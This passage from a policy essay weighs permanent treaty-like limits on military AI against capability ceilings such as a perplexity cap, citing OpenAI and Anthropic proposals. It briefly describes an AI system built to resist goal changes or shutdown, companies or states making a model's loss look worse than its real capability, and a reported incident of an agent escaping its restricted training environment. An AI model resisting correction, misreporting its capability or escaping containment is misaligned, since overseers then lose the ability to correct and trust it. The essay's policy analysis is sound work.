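A text that nobody can change also preserves its drafters' mistakes. Americans writing one in 1800 might have permanently committed their country to a foreign policy that protected slavery. Today's drafters are presumably wrong about some things too, and they know very little about the weapons and forms of influence that AGI might make possible. They might ban sending soldiers across borders but leave the state free to take over another country's computer networks, or ban all interference and so prevent the state from stopping a genocide.

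A system that passed its limits on to every successor would also conflict with safety. Many researchers want people to be able to change an AI system's goals or shut it down when something goes wrong, and this system would have to resist that kind of change. Patell and Guest recognise the conflict and warn that the same technology could preserve malicious principles as easily as respect for sovereignty. If engineers had made a mistake in training the system, a guarantee that the government could not undo would also prevent it from correcting the mistake.

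One reply is to make only a few narrow prohibitions permanent, such as a ban on helping with a first strike against another country. The drafters are less likely to regret a short list, and people could still correct everything else about the system. But narrower rules also limit ambition less. A ban on first strikes, for example, would not stop the state from collecting bases, buying up foreign ports or dictating terms of trade.

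Another option is to require foreign consent for amendments. The United States and China might each have to approve any change to the limits in the other's military AI. An ambitious president could then not remove the limits alone. But a foreign government could refuse to let the United States repair a dangerous fault until it got something in return. A better arrangement might let each country switch off its own systems at any time, since a disabled system can't be used against anyone, but require joint approval to change their limits. Inspectors would still have to check that the government had not switched on an unlimited replacement.

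Expiry dates would make mistakes temporary. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains MacAskill's essay, includes "explicitly temporary commitments" in its chapter on keeping options open. But an aggressive government can wait for a fixed date, just as it can wait for a deposit repayable on a fixed day. It would be safer for the limit to expire when a particular event occurred, such as rivals developing comparable AI, or to renew automatically for short periods unless both sides agreed to end it.

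### Limiting capability instead

All these devices let a state become extremely powerful and then try to restrict how it uses that power. A limit on the AI itself would reduce the power. In late 2026, leaders of the two best-known American AI companies publicly discussed such limits, though they worried mainly about people losing control of AI and only indirectly about one country dominating others.

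In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, say they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. Altman and Brockman did not say what level it should be set at, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that cheated.

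Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

The loss for each small piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten probability would have an average loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower numbers are better. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at the evaluation group METR doubts that this is exactly the right measure but prefers it to counting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

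Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks. One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

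Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. And companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Alongside loss, he would track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

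A state could exploit the same weaknesses. A government that wanted more power could report an unimpressive loss for a military model that was very good at planning cyberattacks, much as lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. If a government then abandoned the limit, it might gain several years' progress within months, leaving other countries little time to prepare.

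Even so, limiting capability has two advantages over limiting aims. Inspectors would not have to decide what counts as trampling another country. Breaking the limit would also take longer, because a government would have to train a more powerful model, and rivals might notice a large training run in time to respond. Removing the refusals from an existing model might be quick and cheap.

A shared ceiling could also narrow the gap between countries. If the leader was 12 months ahead and waited at the ceiling for nine months, its followers could cut the lead to three. The leader's government would still have the advantage if it owned more chips and could run more copies of equally good models. The ceiling would also have to cover foreign laboratories and secret government projects, which a voluntary agreement among American companies would not do.

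The companies have begun with much smaller steps. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models when an agent escaped its restricted training environment, and the company said the competitive disadvantage was real, according to Constantin. A country racing a rival would face the same disadvantage. While several countries are at similar levels, each has a reason to accept a ceiling that also stops the others. A country already years ahead would give up far more, and would gain little from its rivals' promise to stop at a level they had not reached.
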